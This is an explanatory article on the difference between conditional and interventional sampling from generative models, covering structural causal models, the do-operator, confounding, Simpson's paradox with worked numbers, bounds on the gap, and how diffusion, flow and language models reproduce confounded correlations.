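# Conditional and interventional sampling from generative models: how shared causes produce misleading samples

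## What is the difference between conditioning a generative model and intervening on it?

A generative model is a probability distribution that a computer program learns from data and uses to generate new examples, such as images or rows in a table of patient records. Users often specify a value x for one variable X and sample the rest. A *conditional sample* is a draw from P(y | x), the distribution of the outcome Y among cases in which X happened to be x. An *interventional sample* is a draw from P(y | do(x)), the distribution Y would have if someone set X to x from outside. The two distributions can coincide but often differ, and a model that has learned only to reproduce its data produces conditional samples.

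*Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) gives a medical example of why the difference matters. A doctor gives expensive treatments to very ill patients and cheap ones to fairly healthy patients. Even if the treatments work equally well, expensive treatment is associated with poor recovery in the records, because the patients who received it were sicker to begin with. A model trained on these records and conditioned on expensive treatment therefore generates patients who recover badly. These samples accurately describe the patients who got the treatment, but they are wrong as a forecast of what would happen if the hospital gave it to everyone.

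### Conditioning is selection

The model learns a joint distribution P(v₁, …, vₙ), which assigns a probability to every combination of values of the variables. The most literal way to condition it on X = x is to draw complete examples and keep only those in which X is x. Statisticians call this rejection sampling. *CausalGAN* (2017), a system that generates pictures of faces along with labels such as "male" or "mustache", conditions on a label this way.

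Filtering wastes most of the draws when x is rare, so it is common to train a network that takes x as an input and produces Y directly. This saves computation without changing the target distribution. *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues, 2020) explains that a model fitted to recorded pairs (x, y) converges to P(y | x), even when an unrecorded variable affected both x and y. Giving the network a value of x therefore approximates the result of filtering, which may differ from the result of setting x in the world.

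The order in which a model computes things also does not show what causes what. The chain rule of probability allows anyone to write a joint distribution as a product of conditional distributions in any order. Some image models go pixel by pixel and language models go word by word, and neither order needs to match the order of causes. Kaddour and colleagues give an example with four variables, which are the season, the rain, a lawn sprinkler and the slipperiness of the pavement. One can factorise their joint distribution from season to slipperiness, or start with slipperiness and work back to the weather. Both versions imply the same conditional independences and fit the data equally well, but only the first is plausible as a causal account, because a slippery pavement does not cause rain.

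### Structural causal models and the do-operator

Defining an intervention requires more than a joint distribution. Pearl (2009) explains in *Causal inference in statistics* that a distribution does not specify how it would change if external conditions changed. This information has to come from assumptions about how each variable gets its value.

A *structural causal model* (SCM) states those assumptions as equations, one per variable:

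Vᵢ = fᵢ(PAᵢ, εᵢ)

Here PAᵢ stands for the direct causes, or *parents*, of Vᵢ, and εᵢ is a noise term that covers everything the model leaves unexplained. The noise terms are independent of one another, so anything that influences two variables must appear in the model as a variable of its own. (Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) note in *Causal Inference* that some authors also apply the name to models with correlated noise.)

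In an SCM, the right-hand side of each equation determines the left-hand side, never the reverse. Pearl illustrates this with a disease X and a symptom Y, where y = βx + u and u collects the other influences on the symptom. The equation can be solved for x algebraically, but an SCM does not allow this rearrangement because it would represent the symptom as a cause of the disease. The *causal graph* records these directions with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, and it contains no cycles.

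In the doctor's case, let U be the patient's health before treatment, X the treatment and Y the recovery. The graph has arrows from U to X and from U to Y, plus an arrow from X to Y if the treatment affects recovery. U is a *confounder*, a shared cause of X and Y. A path in the graph is any sequence of connected arrows, whichever way they point, and a *backdoor path* is a path between X and Y that begins with an arrow into X. Here the backdoor path is X ← U → Y, and it leaves treatment and recovery correlated even if the treatment has no effect.

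Whether a variable confounds X and Y depends on what causes what, which correlations alone cannot establish. Pearl shows that a confounder therefore cannot be defined as any variable correlated with both X and Y. Suppose a drug prevents strokes by lowering blood pressure. Blood pressure is correlated with both the drug and strokes, but it is not a confounder, because it is how the drug works.

In an SCM, the intervention do(x) replaces the equation for X with the constant X = x and leaves all the other equations unchanged. This removes the arrows into X from the graph but keeps the arrows out of it. P(y | do(x)) is the ordinary distribution of Y in the altered model.

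The same operation has a simple form in terms of probabilities. An unaltered SCM gives a joint distribution that factorises along the graph, with one factor P(vᵢ | paᵢ) for each variable given its parents. Intervening on X removes the factor for X and keeps the others:

P(v₁, …, vₙ | do(x)) = ∏ P(vᵢ | paᵢ), with the product running over every Vᵢ except X

This holds for combinations of values in which X equals x; all others get probability zero. The formula is the *truncated factorisation*. Wang and colleagues trace it to Robins, who introduced it in 1986 as the g-formula, before others rediscovered it under different names. For the doctor's three variables, the joint distribution is P(u) P(x | u) P(y | x, u), and after the intervention P(u) P(y | x, u) remains. Summing over u gives

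P(y | do(x)) = Σᵤ P(u) P(y | x, u)

Conditioning keeps the deleted factor P(x | u), the doctor's prescribing habits, and so lets the treatment serve as evidence about the patient's health.

We can also use the formula to sample by drawing the variables in causal order, but setting X to x instead of using its equation. *Causality-Encoded Diffusion Models for Interventional Sampling and Edge Inference* (2026) applies this procedure to a diffusion model (a model that turns random noise into data step by step) built around a known causal graph.

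All of this assumes that an intervention "leaves all the other equations alone". This assumption, called autonomy or modularity, is a substantive claim about the world. Wang and colleagues give cases in which it fails. Administering a treatment may change how patients behave or how the outcome is measured. The intervention then also changes the equation for Y, and the truncated factorisation gives wrong predictions.

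*CausalGAN* illustrates the difference with generated faces. Its graph contains an arrow from "male" to "mustache". Conditioning on a mustache produces only men, because practically everyone with a mustache in the training data is a man. Setting the mustache label by intervention produces both men and women with mustaches, even though the combination of "female" and "mustache" never appeared during training. Putting a mustache on someone does not change their sex, so the proportion of men should stay at 42%, the same as in the whole dataset.

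The difference in this case doesn't require a third variable, because sex, the outcome of interest, is itself a cause of the variable that the user sets. The path from "mustache" to "male" therefore begins with an arrow into "mustache". Kaddour and colleagues' survey gives a similar example of an espresso machine, where the gauge reading is good evidence about the boiler pressure, but forcing the needle to zero doesn't change the pressure.

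Observing a cause and setting it can give the same distribution of its effect. *Deep Structural Causal Models for Tractable Counterfactual Inference* (2020) reports an example from a trained model of handwritten digits, where the thickness t of the strokes causes their brightness i. Observing the thickness and setting it give identical distributions of brightness. Observing the brightness shifts the distribution of thickness considerably, while setting the brightness leaves it unchanged, so P(t | do(i)) = P(t). In general, a conditional sample of Y given X is also an interventional one when there is no backdoor path from X to Y.

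### A fair coin

The smallest example of a confounder is a single coin flip shown on two screens. Let U be a fair flip, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and let X and Y be the results the screens display, so X = U and Y = U. Neither screen affects the other.

| Coin U | Recorded (X, Y) | Kept when conditioning on X = 1? | (X, Y) under do(X = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | no | (1, 0) |
| 1 | (1, 1) | yes | (1, 1) |

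Conditioning on X = 1 discards every flip that came up tails. The remaining flips are all heads, so the second screen also shows 1, and P(Y=1 | X=1) = 1. Intervening means rewiring the first screen to display 1 whatever the coin does. The coin still lands heads half the time and the second screen still shows the result, so P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) = ½. The truncated factorisation gives the same value, ½ · 0 + ½ · 1 = ½.

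The pair (1, 0) makes up half of the interventional samples but never appears in the recorded data. A model that has learned the data perfectly assigns this pair probability zero, so filtering the model's samples will never produce it.

Sargsyan (2026), in *A Cubical Formalisation of Topos Causal Models*, proves this inequality in Cubical Agda, a programming language that verifies proofs as it compiles them. The theorem covers a coin with any probability p of heads strictly between 0 and 1. The interventional answer is p and the conditional answer is 1, with p = 1/2 given as a specific example. Sargsyan also proves that do(X=0) and do(X=1) yield the same distribution for Y, as they should when no arrow runs from X to Y. The probability theory comes from a companion development, *A cubical formalisation of conditional independence, Bayesian conditioning, and Pearl's d-separation soundness*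 (2026), which verifies Pearl's rules for reasoning with the do-operator.

Sargsyan acknowledges that observing and intervening were already known to differ. The formal treatment places the difference in the mechanisms that generate the values. The event "X = 1" is the same whether someone observes it or brings it about, so no description of the event can separate the two. Sargsyan also considers representing an intervention as the part of the original model in which X already equals x, but points out that this describes selection, which is another name for conditioning.

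The shared cause can be much more complicated than a coin. In *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks*, Snæbjarnarson, Svete and colleagues (2026) draw automata at random, each a simple machine that emits strings with fixed probabilities, and train language models on the strings to learn how performance depends on the number of times a given feature occurs in the training set. Conditioning on a certain count over-represents automata that readily produce the feature, and those automata may be easier or harder to learn for unrelated reasons. Intervening, by making each automaton produce exactly that count, leaves the mix of automata unchanged. The two methods gave different answers in all three experimental settings, and in one of them the correlational trend was the opposite of the causal one.

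### Observation, intervention and counterfactual

Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, which *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) summarises as seeing, doing and imagining. Seeing covers questions about observation, such as what we can infer about a disease from a symptom. Doing covers questions about intervention, such as whether my headache will go if I take aspirin. Imagining covers counterfactual questions about a case whose outcome is known, such as whether my headache would have gone without the aspirin.

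The upper two levels, interventions and counterfactuals, are easy to confuse, and Wang and colleagues illustrate the difference with a bet. Someone offers you $10,000 for predicting a coin flip; you say heads, and lose. As a policy, saying heads is worth as much as saying tails, so the interventional effect is zero. Given what happened, though, saying tails would have won you $10,000. Ibeling and Icard (2021) prove in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* that answers on the second level determine those on the third only in a set of models that is negligible in a precise topological sense. The contrast between conditional and interventional samples concerns only the first two levels.

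### Setting a variable in the world and editing a network

"Intervention" has another meaning in AI research, which causes confusion. Researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks often overwrite an internal activation to see how the output changes. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) shows that this exactly fits the definition of the do-operator. For example, suppose a small network computes H₁ = f₁(X), then H₂ = f₂(H₁), then Y = f₃(H₂). These are structural equations, and fixing a neuron at zero replaces part of one of them with a constant.

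The variables in that SCM, however, are activations. According to *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), such experiments support claims about influence within the model. They do not support the same claims about the patients, coins or film reviewers that the training data describe. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) treats a language model's computation as a causal graph, but explicitly does not claim that networks form causal models of their training data.

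*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) discusses the well-known "sentiment neuron", which Radford and colleagues found in a text model. The neuron's activation tracked whether a review was positive or negative. The model generated negative text when they fixed the activation at zero and positive text when they fixed it at one, so the neuron has a causal effect on the text. The experiment did not change any reviewer's mood, so it does not show that the generated text matches what reviewers would write if someone changed their mood.

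In the coin example, a network could learn the recorded pairs and produce Y by copying a hidden unit that stores X. Overwriting that unit with 1 would make the network output Y = 1 every time, which gives samples conditioned on X = 1. The overwrite is a valid intervention on the network, whose own graph has an arrow from the unit to the output. But there is no arrow between the two screens themselves, so setting X on the real screen leaves the probability that Y = 1 at one half.

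## Why do conditional samples carry correlations produced by shared causes?

Conditioning on X = x uses X as evidence about its causes. If one of those causes also affects Y, conditioning changes how often that cause appears in the samples, which shifts the distribution of Y. Setting X by intervention provides no evidence about its causes, so they appear as often as they do in the whole population.

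### The gap formula

Let U stand for all the confounders of X and Y taken together, and suppose for now that nothing else produces a non-causal correlation between X and Y. The law of total probability splits the conditional distribution by the value of U:

P(y | x) = Σᵤ P(y | x, u) P(u | x)

The truncated factorisation gives the interventional distribution:

P(y | do(x)) = Σᵤ P(y | x, u) P(u)

Both lines average the same quantity, P(y | x, u), which is the distribution of outcomes among cases with confounders u and X = x. Only the weight on u differs, and Bayes' rule gives the ratio of the two weights:

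P(u | x) / P(u) = P(x | u) / P(x)

The numerator on the right, P(x | u), is the *assignment mechanism*, the rule that set X's values in the training data. In medical records, it is how often doctors gave treatment x to patients in condition u. *A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning* (Cho, 2024) derives both distributions this way and identifies the ratio P(x | u)/P(x) as the main difference between them. If severely ill patients received the treatment twice as often as patients in general, they appear twice as often in the conditional samples as they should in a forecast of the treatment's effects.

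Subtracting the second distribution from the first gives the size of the error:

P(y | x) − P(y | do(x)) = Σᵤ P(y | x, u) [P(u | x) − P(u)] = Cov(P(x | U), P(y | x, U)) / P(x)

The covariance is taken over the population distribution P(u). It is positive when the kinds of cases that tend to receive x also tend to have outcome y, and negative when they tend not to have it. It is zero if either probability is the same for every u, so U distorts the samples only if it affects both X and Y.

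The formula applies to one outcome at a time, so the same set of samples can have the wrong distribution for some features and the right one for others. Samples of treated patients may have the wrong recovery rate but the right distribution of blood types, if blood type is unrelated to illness or treatment. Greenland, Robins and Pearl (1999), in *Confounding and Collapsibility in Causal Inference*, give an extreme case. Two groups of patients may differ in their chances of surviving five years, which confounds a comparison of five-year survival, but we should not expect confounding in 200-year survival, because no one will live that long under any treatment.

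### An example with illness and treatment

Suppose half of all patients are severely ill (U = 1) and the other half mildly ill (U = 0). Doctors treat 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones. Recovery depends on both severity and treatment:

| | Untreated | Treated |
|---|---|---|
| Mild (U = 0) | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Severe (U = 1) | 0.3 | 0.4 |

Treatment raises the chance of recovery by 0.10 in both groups. Overall, doctors treat half of the patients, since 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. By Bayes' rule, the share of severe cases among the treated is 0.5 × 0.8 / 0.5 = 0.8, and among the untreated it is 0.5 × 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.2. The conditional recovery rates are therefore

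P(Y=1 | X=1) = 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.50

P(Y=1 | X=0) = 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.70

An intervention leaves the share of severe cases at one half:

P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) = 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.65

P(Y=1 | do(X=0)) = 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.55

Conditional samples make the treatment look harmful, with a recovery rate 0.20 lower among the treated. Interventional samples show the true benefit of 0.10. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. The expected make-up of 1,000 samples of each kind shows where it comes from:

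| 1,000 samples from | Severe cases | Severe cases that recover | Mild cases that recover | All recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(y \| X=1) | 800 | 320 | 180 | 500 |
| P(y \| X=0) | 200 | 60 | 640 | 700 |
| P(y \| do(X=1)) | 500 | 200 | 450 | 650 |
| P(y \| do(X=0)) | 500 | 150 | 400 | 550 |

The only error in the conditional samples is the number of severe cases. Of the 800 severe cases in the first row, 320 recover, which is the correct 40% for severe patients who get the treatment. No individual sample is wrong, so looking at generated patients one by one would not reveal the error.

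Greenland and colleagues split a comparison of this kind into an effect and a bias. The split relies on a number that nobody observes, which is how often the treated patients would have recovered without treatment. Here we can calculate it: 80% of them are severe, so the answer is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.40. The apparent effect is then

0.50 − 0.70 = (0.50 − 0.40) + (0.40 − 0.70) = 0.10 − 0.30

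The treatment adds 0.10 to the treated group's recovery rate, but that group would have done worse than the untreated by 0.30 anyway.

Changing the doctors' habits changes the conditional samples even if the illness and the drug stay the same. Let q be the probability that a severe patient gets treated, and let 1 − q be the probability for a mild patient. By the same steps as before, the recovery rate among treated patients minus the rate among untreated patients is 0.6 − q. At q = 0.8, this gives the apparent harm of 0.20. At q = 0.6, the treatment appears to do nothing. At q = 0.5, the doctors ignore severity, and the difference is the true benefit of 0.10. At q = 0.2, the doctors mostly treat mild cases, and the apparent benefit is 0.40. If a separate generative model were trained on the records of each of four hospitals with these habits, each model would learn a different effect for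 the same drug, even though each would accurately summarize its hospital's records.

Rezende and colleagues show the same dependence for an artificial agent that learns from its own past behaviour. The agent visits a forest and meets a teddy bear or a grizzly bear with equal probability. Hugging the teddy earns a reward of 1 and hugging the grizzly earns −0.5, so hugging without looking earns 0.25 on average. If the agent has mostly hugged teddies and run from grizzlies, a model that predicts reward from actions alone learns to predict a reward of nearly 1 for visiting the forest and hugging. The agent's policy is the assignment mechanism here, and it appears explicitly in the formula for what the model learns. If the agent can also stay at home for a reward of 0.6, planning with this model leads it to choose the forest, where it can earn at most 0.5 on average even if it looks at the bear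 before deciding.

### How large the gap can be

The distance between the two outcome distributions is never larger than the shift that conditioning causes in the confounders, when both are measured by *total variation distance* (TVD). TVD is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities in two distributions. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. It also equals the largest difference in the probability of any single event under the two distributions, so it limits the error in any yes-or-no question about the samples.

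The claim is that

TVD(P(Y | x), P(Y | do(x))) ≤ TVD(P(U | x), P(U))

The proof begins with the gap formula. The left-hand side is

½ Σ_y | Σᵤ P(y | x, u) [P(u | x) − P(u)] |

The absolute value of a sum is at most the sum of the absolute values, so this is no larger than

½ Σ_y Σᵤ P(y | x, u) |P(u | x) − P(u)|

For each u, the probabilities P(y | x, u) add up to 1 over y, so summing over y first leaves ½ Σᵤ |P(u | x) − P(u)|, which is the right-hand side.

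This is a case of the data-processing inequality. In information theory, a *channel* is a rule that turns each input into a random output, and sending two distributions through the same channel cannot move them further apart. *Total Variation Meets Differential Privacy* (2023) states this inequality for a family of distances that includes TVD. Here the inputs are the two distributions of U, and the channel is P(y | x, u), which is the same for conditioning and intervening.

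In the example, conditioning on treatment moves the share of severe cases from 0.5 to 0.8, a TVD of 0.30. The conditional and interventional recovery rates are 0.50 and 0.65, a TVD of 0.15, which is within the bound. *Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks* (Polyanskiy and Wu, 2015) explains a tighter bound, in which the TVD between a channel's outputs is at most the TVD between its inputs multiplied by Dobrushin's coefficient. This coefficient is the largest TVD between the outputs for any two fixed inputs. Treated patients recover with probability 0.9 if mild and 0.4 if severe, so the coefficient is 0.5, and 0.5 × 0.30 gives exactly 0.15. The match is exact because U has only two values. With more values, the TVD between the outputs can be smaller than the product.

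The gap is thus limited by how much X reveals about U and how much U affects Y once X is fixed. For the coin shown on two screens, the second screen copies the coin perfectly, so the coefficient is 1. Seeing a 1 on the first screen raises the probability of heads from ½ to 1, and the probability of a 1 on the second screen rises by the same amount.

*Causal Channels* (Shu, 2021) proves a related bound that covers all values of X together. The absolute differences between the conditional and interventional distributions, summed over every x and y, total at most δ divided by the probability of the rarest value of X, where δ = Σ |P(x, u) − P(x)P(u)| measures how far X and U are from independent. In the illness example, δ is 0.6 and the rarest value has probability 0.5, so the limit is 1.2, while the actual total is 0.6. Shu suggests using such results for "weak" experiments, in which the experimenter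 makes X only approximately independent of its surroundings. If the dependence is slight, the conditional distribution is close to the interventional one even when U strongly influences Y.

This guarantee is weak for unusual values of X because it divides by the rarest probability. Rare values do leave more room for error, as the TVD bound shows. The cases with X = x are part of the population, so P(u) is at least P(x) P(u | x) for every u, and therefore TVD(P(U | x), P(U)) is at most 1 − P(x), whatever the confounders are. If doctors treat 99% of patients, samples conditioned on treatment can misstate the recovery rate by at most 0.01, while samples conditioned on no treatment could be wrong by up to 0.99. When X is a long piece of text or an exact measurement, every value is so rare that this limit is close to 1 and rules out almost no error.

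### When the two kinds of sample agree

The gap disappears if X is independent of U in the training data. *Randomisation* achieves this by assigning X by chance, so that P(x | u) = P(x) for every u. The weights P(u | x) and P(u) are then equal, so the ordinary conditional distribution is the interventional one, as Hu and Li (2022) note in *A Causal Lens for Controllable Text Generation*. The probability of treatment doesn't have to be 50%. If a lottery gives the treatment to 10% of patients regardless of severity, half of those treated will be severe cases and 65% of all treated patients will recover, the same as under do(X = 1).

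Randomisation guarantees this only for the distribution the patients come from. Greenland and colleagues point out that randomised experiments can still be confounded, because the groups may differ by chance or because of systematic problems in how patients receive the treatment and whether they comply. Randomising can also be impractical. Rezende and colleagues consider an agent that chooses its actions without regard to its situation. This would remove the bias in the forest example, but in complicated environments the agent would need an enormous amount of data before it came across anything interesting.

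The samples also agree if X and Y share no causes, Y does not cause X, and the data are not a selected subset, even if X has many causes of its own. Suppose doctors choose between two drugs according to which pharmacy is nearer, and distance to the pharmacy affects recovery only through that choice. Conditioning on a drug then changes where the simulated patients live, but P(y | x, u) is the same at every distance, so the covariance in the gap formula is zero. Large differences between the treated and untreated groups therefore do not by themselves make the comparison misleading.

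A third way to make the conditional and interventional distributions agree is to hold all the confounders fixed. Among patients with the same u, X gives no further information about U, so P(y | x, u) = P(y | do(x), u). A model conditioned on severe illness gives a recovery rate of 0.4 with treatment and 0.3 without, and both are correct forecasts for severe patients. Averaging P(y | x, u) over P(u) gives the interventional distribution for the whole population, provided that some patients at each value of u received x. Otherwise, the data contain no cases from which to learn P(y | x, u) for some values of u.

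Holding shared causes fixed corrects the samples only if all of them are included. If age also affects both treatment and recovery, holding only severity fixed leaves the path through age open, and the samples are still wrong by the amount the gap formula gives for age within each severity group. As Pearl argues, correlations alone cannot identify confounders, so we need to know how the data arose to claim that a list of them is complete.

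The conditional and interventional recovery rates can also agree by coincidence. When a confounder takes several values, some kinds of case may raise the recovery rate while others lower it by the same amount, making the covariance zero. A change in the assignment mechanism would end this agreement, so it is no reason to trust a model in a different hospital.

Confounding can also hide a real effect, as at q = 0.6 above. Cho gives a linear example in which increasing u by one unit raises v by 0.1, while a shared cause that tends to increase u directly lowers v. The two influences almost cancel, leaving practically no correlation between u and v. Conditional samples of v would look the same for any value of u, even though setting u would change v.

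### Reverse causation and selection

Two other situations make conditional and interventional samples differ without any confounder. The first is that Y causes X, as in the mustache example, where Y is a person's sex. Bayes' rule then applies to Y directly:

P(y | x) = P(y) P(x | y) / P(x), whereas P(y | do(x)) = P(y)

The same reweighting occurs when the outcome takes the place of U. Rezende and colleagues mention a medical model that could learn that leaving the hospital makes people more likely to be healthy. Suppose half the patients on a ward are healthy by Friday, and the hospital discharges 90% of the healthy patients and 10% of the others. Of those who leave, 90% are healthy. If the hospital sent everyone home, and this didn't affect anyone's health, only 50% of those leaving would be healthy.

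The other situation is selection on a common effect of X and Y, which causal researchers call a *collider* because two arrows meet at it. Suppose 10% of people have a broken leg and, independently, 10% have pneumonia. A hospital admits exactly those with at least one of the two conditions, and a database contains only its patients. Among the patients with a broken leg, 10% have pneumonia. All the patients without a broken leg have pneumonia, because otherwise they would not have been admitted. A model trained on this database would generate patients among whom a broken leg seems to protect against pneumonia, even though breaking a leg has no effect on pneumonia.

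Cho calls this explaining away. Once we know that someone is in hospital, learning one reason for being there makes the other less likely. The problem arises even if X is decided by chance, as broken legs are in this example, because the selection happens afterwards. Cho adds that separating the causal effect from the effect of selection requires the cases that selection removed, here the people who never went to hospital. Any training-set filter can create a correlation in this way if X and Y both influence whether an example passes.

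### Trained text and image generators

The formulas describe a model that has learned its training distribution perfectly. Hu and Li measured how much of a correlation in the training data actual text generators reproduce. They selected customer reviews so that 90% of the restaurant reviews were positive and 90% of the reviews of other businesses were negative, then trained a language model to write a review with a given sentiment. Sentiment is X, the text is Y and the type of business is the confounder. A model that learns this correlation will tend to write a restaurant review when asked for a positive one.

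A separate classifier then judged what type of business each generated review was about. In 78.7% of the samples, positive sentiment went with restaurants or negative sentiment with other businesses, compared with the 50% expected if sentiment and type of business were unrelated. In a second test, the researchers trained on data in which each gender was paired with one of two groups of occupations 95% of the time, then asked for biographies of men or women. The pairing held in 84.7% of the generated biographies.

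These figures probably understate the correlations the models learned. The classifiers were right 85% of the time on reviews and 90% on biographies, and their mistakes pull the measured rates towards 50%. If the classifiers err equally in both directions, and as often on generated text as on real text, the true rates would be about 91% and 93%, nearly the same as in the training data.

The same reasoning applies when Y is a picture. *A Causal Bootstrap for Diverse Image Generation under Unobserved Confounding* (2026) warns that if a hidden cause affects both an image and an attribute such as age or a smile, images conditioned on the attribute can differ from images in which someone has set it. *DoubleGen* (2025) tries to generate celebrity faces as they would look if everyone were smiling. The paper calls training a diffusion model only on the smiling faces "naïve" because it ignores confounding,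 and lists 31 other recorded attributes that might differ between people who smile in photographs and people who don't.

### Training corpora drawn from known automata

In natural data the interventional distribution is usually unknown, so conditional samples cannot be checked against it. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues avoided this problem by studying random automata, where they could both condition and intervene on the number of times a feature occurs in a training corpus.

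The automaton is the confounder. Conditioning on N occurrences of the feature in the corpus averages the trained model's score over P(automaton | N occurrences), while intervening to set that number averages it over P(automaton). These two distributions are the weights P(u | x) and P(u) in the gap formula.

For the conditional version, the researchers drew a corpus from each of many automata, counted the feature and trained a model on the result. The interventional version requires a corpus with exactly N occurrences of the feature from every chosen automaton, including those that would hardly ever produce one. Drawing corpora until one has N occurrences is impractical because the chance of getting one falls exponentially as N moves away from the automaton's usual count.

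They instead replaced each transition probability in the automaton with a list containing one entry for every possible count, and defined multiplication of these lists so that counts add along a path. Summing over paths then gives, for each state, the probability that the rest of the string will contain n more occurrences. A sampler can use these probabilities to divide the N occurrences among the strings of the corpus and to choose each symbol according to how many occurrences are still needed. Within one automaton, this is conditioning on the count. It amounts to an intervention because they fix the automaton first and do not let the count influence how much weight each automaton gets.

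Each model's score was how far its predictions were from the automaton's true probabilities at the places where the feature occurs, so lower is better. The experiments used transformers (the architecture behind current language models) and LSTMs (an older kind of network).

One setting used 952 random automata with 50 states each, and the researchers intervened on 97 of them. When they set the number of times a symbol occurred, the error fell as the number rose, as expected if more examples help. In the conditional data, the error first rose, peaking at around 250 occurrences, and then fell. It rose at first because ordinary sampling rarely produces corpora with so few occurrences, and the automata that do produce them happen to be easier to learn. The rise is therefore not evidence that a model with few examples would do worse if it had somewhat more.

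Another setting used a small automaton built by hand, which produces either simple repetitions of one letter or strings with an odd number of *b*s. The researchers varied only its transition probabilities, and again the two curves differed. To check whether this result depended on the hand-built design, they drew one random automaton with 40 states, kept its structure fixed and varied the probabilities. The curves still differed at most of the eight states they plotted. At three of them, when the feature was rare, the conditional and interventional errors differed by a factor of around ten or more, while at another state the curves were almost parallel. The interventional curves in this setting come from only 10 sets of probabilities, against 400 for the conditional ones, so small differences between them mean little, but a tenfold difference is harder to dismiss. Every corpus came from an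 automaton with the same structure, so the transition probabilities alone were enough of a shared cause. They affect both how often a state comes up and how hard it is to learn.

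## At what step do diffusion models, latent-variable models and language models let the correlation in?

The correlation enters wherever a model uses x as evidence about the confounders, replacing P(u) with P(u | x). A latent-variable model does this in one line of the sampling procedure, while a diffusion model does it gradually over many denoising steps. In a language model, this inference depends on whether the confounder comes before or after X in the text.

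### Latent-variable models and flows

A latent-variable model draws hidden numbers from a simple distribution, called the *prior*, and computes the data from them. Suppose the hidden variable U stands for the confounders and the model has learned P(y | x, u). For a conditional sample, we draw u from P(u | x) and then y from P(y | x, u). An interventional sample differs only in the first step, where we draw u from the prior P(u).

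*Combining Interventional and Observational Data Using Causal Reductions* (Ilse, Forré and colleagues, 2021) gives the procedures for conditional and interventional sampling from a normalising flow, a model built from invertible functions. The model has two equations, X = F(U) and Y = G(U, V, X), where U and V are independent standard normal variables. Because F is invertible, x determines u exactly.

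| Step | Sample from P(y \| x) | Sample from P(y \| do(x)) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Draw v from N(0, 1) | Draw v from N(0, 1) |
| 2 | Compute u = F⁻¹(x) | Draw u from N(0, 1) |
| 3 | Compute y = G(u, v, x) | Compute y = G(u, v, x) |

Ilse and colleagues prove that a copy of X, called W, can stand for every hidden confounder even though X determines it exactly, as long as Y does not cause X. They treat W as a cause of both X and Y. In the illness example, W is the treatment the doctor would choose, which stays the same when someone else sets X. Of the patients whose doctors would treat them, 80% are severe cases, and the group's recovery rate with treatment is 0.50. Of the others, only 20% are severe, so treating them would give a recovery rate of 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.80. Conditioning on treatment selects the first group and gives 0.50, while intervening averages over both groups, which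 are equally large, and gives 0.65, as before.

The recipe for sampling assumes we already have a causal model. The records alone could not supply the 0.80, because they include no treated patients whose doctors would have left them untreated. Ilse and colleagues therefore fit G to experimental data as well as records.

Conditional samples can also have the wrong spread. Take X = U and Y = X − 2U + V. Conditioning on X = x fixes U at x, so Y has mean −x and variance 1. Under an intervention that sets X to x, U still varies freely, so Y has mean x and variance 4 + 1 = 5. The conditional samples reverse the direction of the effect and make the outcome look more predictable than it is. For linear models with normally distributed variables, Ilse and colleagues prove that the interventional variance is never smaller than the conditional variance.

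A latent variable in a trained model need not be a confounder. Many models generate both X and Y from one latent variable, with no arrow from X to Y. Such a model could fit the patient records perfectly if its latent variable encoded each combination of treatment and recovery. If we drew the latent variable from its prior and overwrote the treatment, the recovery rate would be 0.60, the average over all the records, with or without treatment. The correct rates are 0.65 with treatment and 0.55 without. Drawing from the prior gives interventional samples only if the model's equations match the causal structure of the world.

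### What a denoising step does

To train a diffusion model, researchers add random noise to images and have a network learn to remove it. The trained model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. Each step follows the *score*, the gradient of the log probability density of noisy images, which is the direction in which a noisy image becomes more probable fastest. Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025), in *How I Met Your Bias*, give the formula

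score = (D(yₜ) − yₜ) / σ²

where yₜ is the noisy image, σ is the noise level and D(yₜ) is the denoised estimate. For an ideal network, D(yₜ) is the average of all the clean images that could lie behind the noise, weighted by their probability.

When the network also receives a condition x, it averages over images that had x in the training data. We can split this average by the value of the confounder:

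D(yₜ, x) = Σᵤ P(u | yₜ, x) D(yₜ, x, u)

At the start, yₜ is pure noise and carries no information about u, so P(u | yₜ, x) equals P(u | x). The first step therefore already moves the image towards images typical of the values of u that x makes likely. As the noise clears, the values of u that guide later steps depend increasingly on the image formed so far.

Roos and colleagues trained a diffusion model on handwritten digits in which each digit usually had its own background colour. During sampling, the noise level fell from 80 to almost zero, and they injected fresh noise over different parts of this range. Noise injected above level 40 or below level 5 made little difference to how often a digit got its usual colour, which suggests that the model settles the colour between those two levels.

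### Guidance exaggerates the correlation

Image generators commonly use *classifier-free guidance* to make their samples fit the condition more closely. During training, the network sometimes receives the condition and sometimes doesn't, so it learns a conditional score s(yₜ | x) and an unconditional score s(yₜ). The sampler then uses

guided score = s(yₜ) + γ [s(yₜ | x) − s(yₜ)]

where γ is the guidance strength. Setting γ = 1 gives ordinary conditioning, and larger values extrapolate beyond it.

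By Bayes' rule, log p(yₜ | x) − log p(yₜ) = log p(x | yₜ) − log p(x). The last term does not depend on the image, so the bracket is the gradient of log p(x | yₜ). It points in the direction that makes the image stronger evidence for x. Features that X causes are evidence for x, but so are features that only share a cause with X, so guidance pushes the sample towards both.

In the ideal case, the guided samples would follow a *tilted* distribution, which Xia, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance*, write as

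p_γ(y | x) ∝ p(y) p(x | y)^γ

*Probability-Flow Distillation* (2026) gives an equivalent form that multiplies the conditional distribution by the likelihood ratio p(y | x)/p(y) raised to the power γ − 1.

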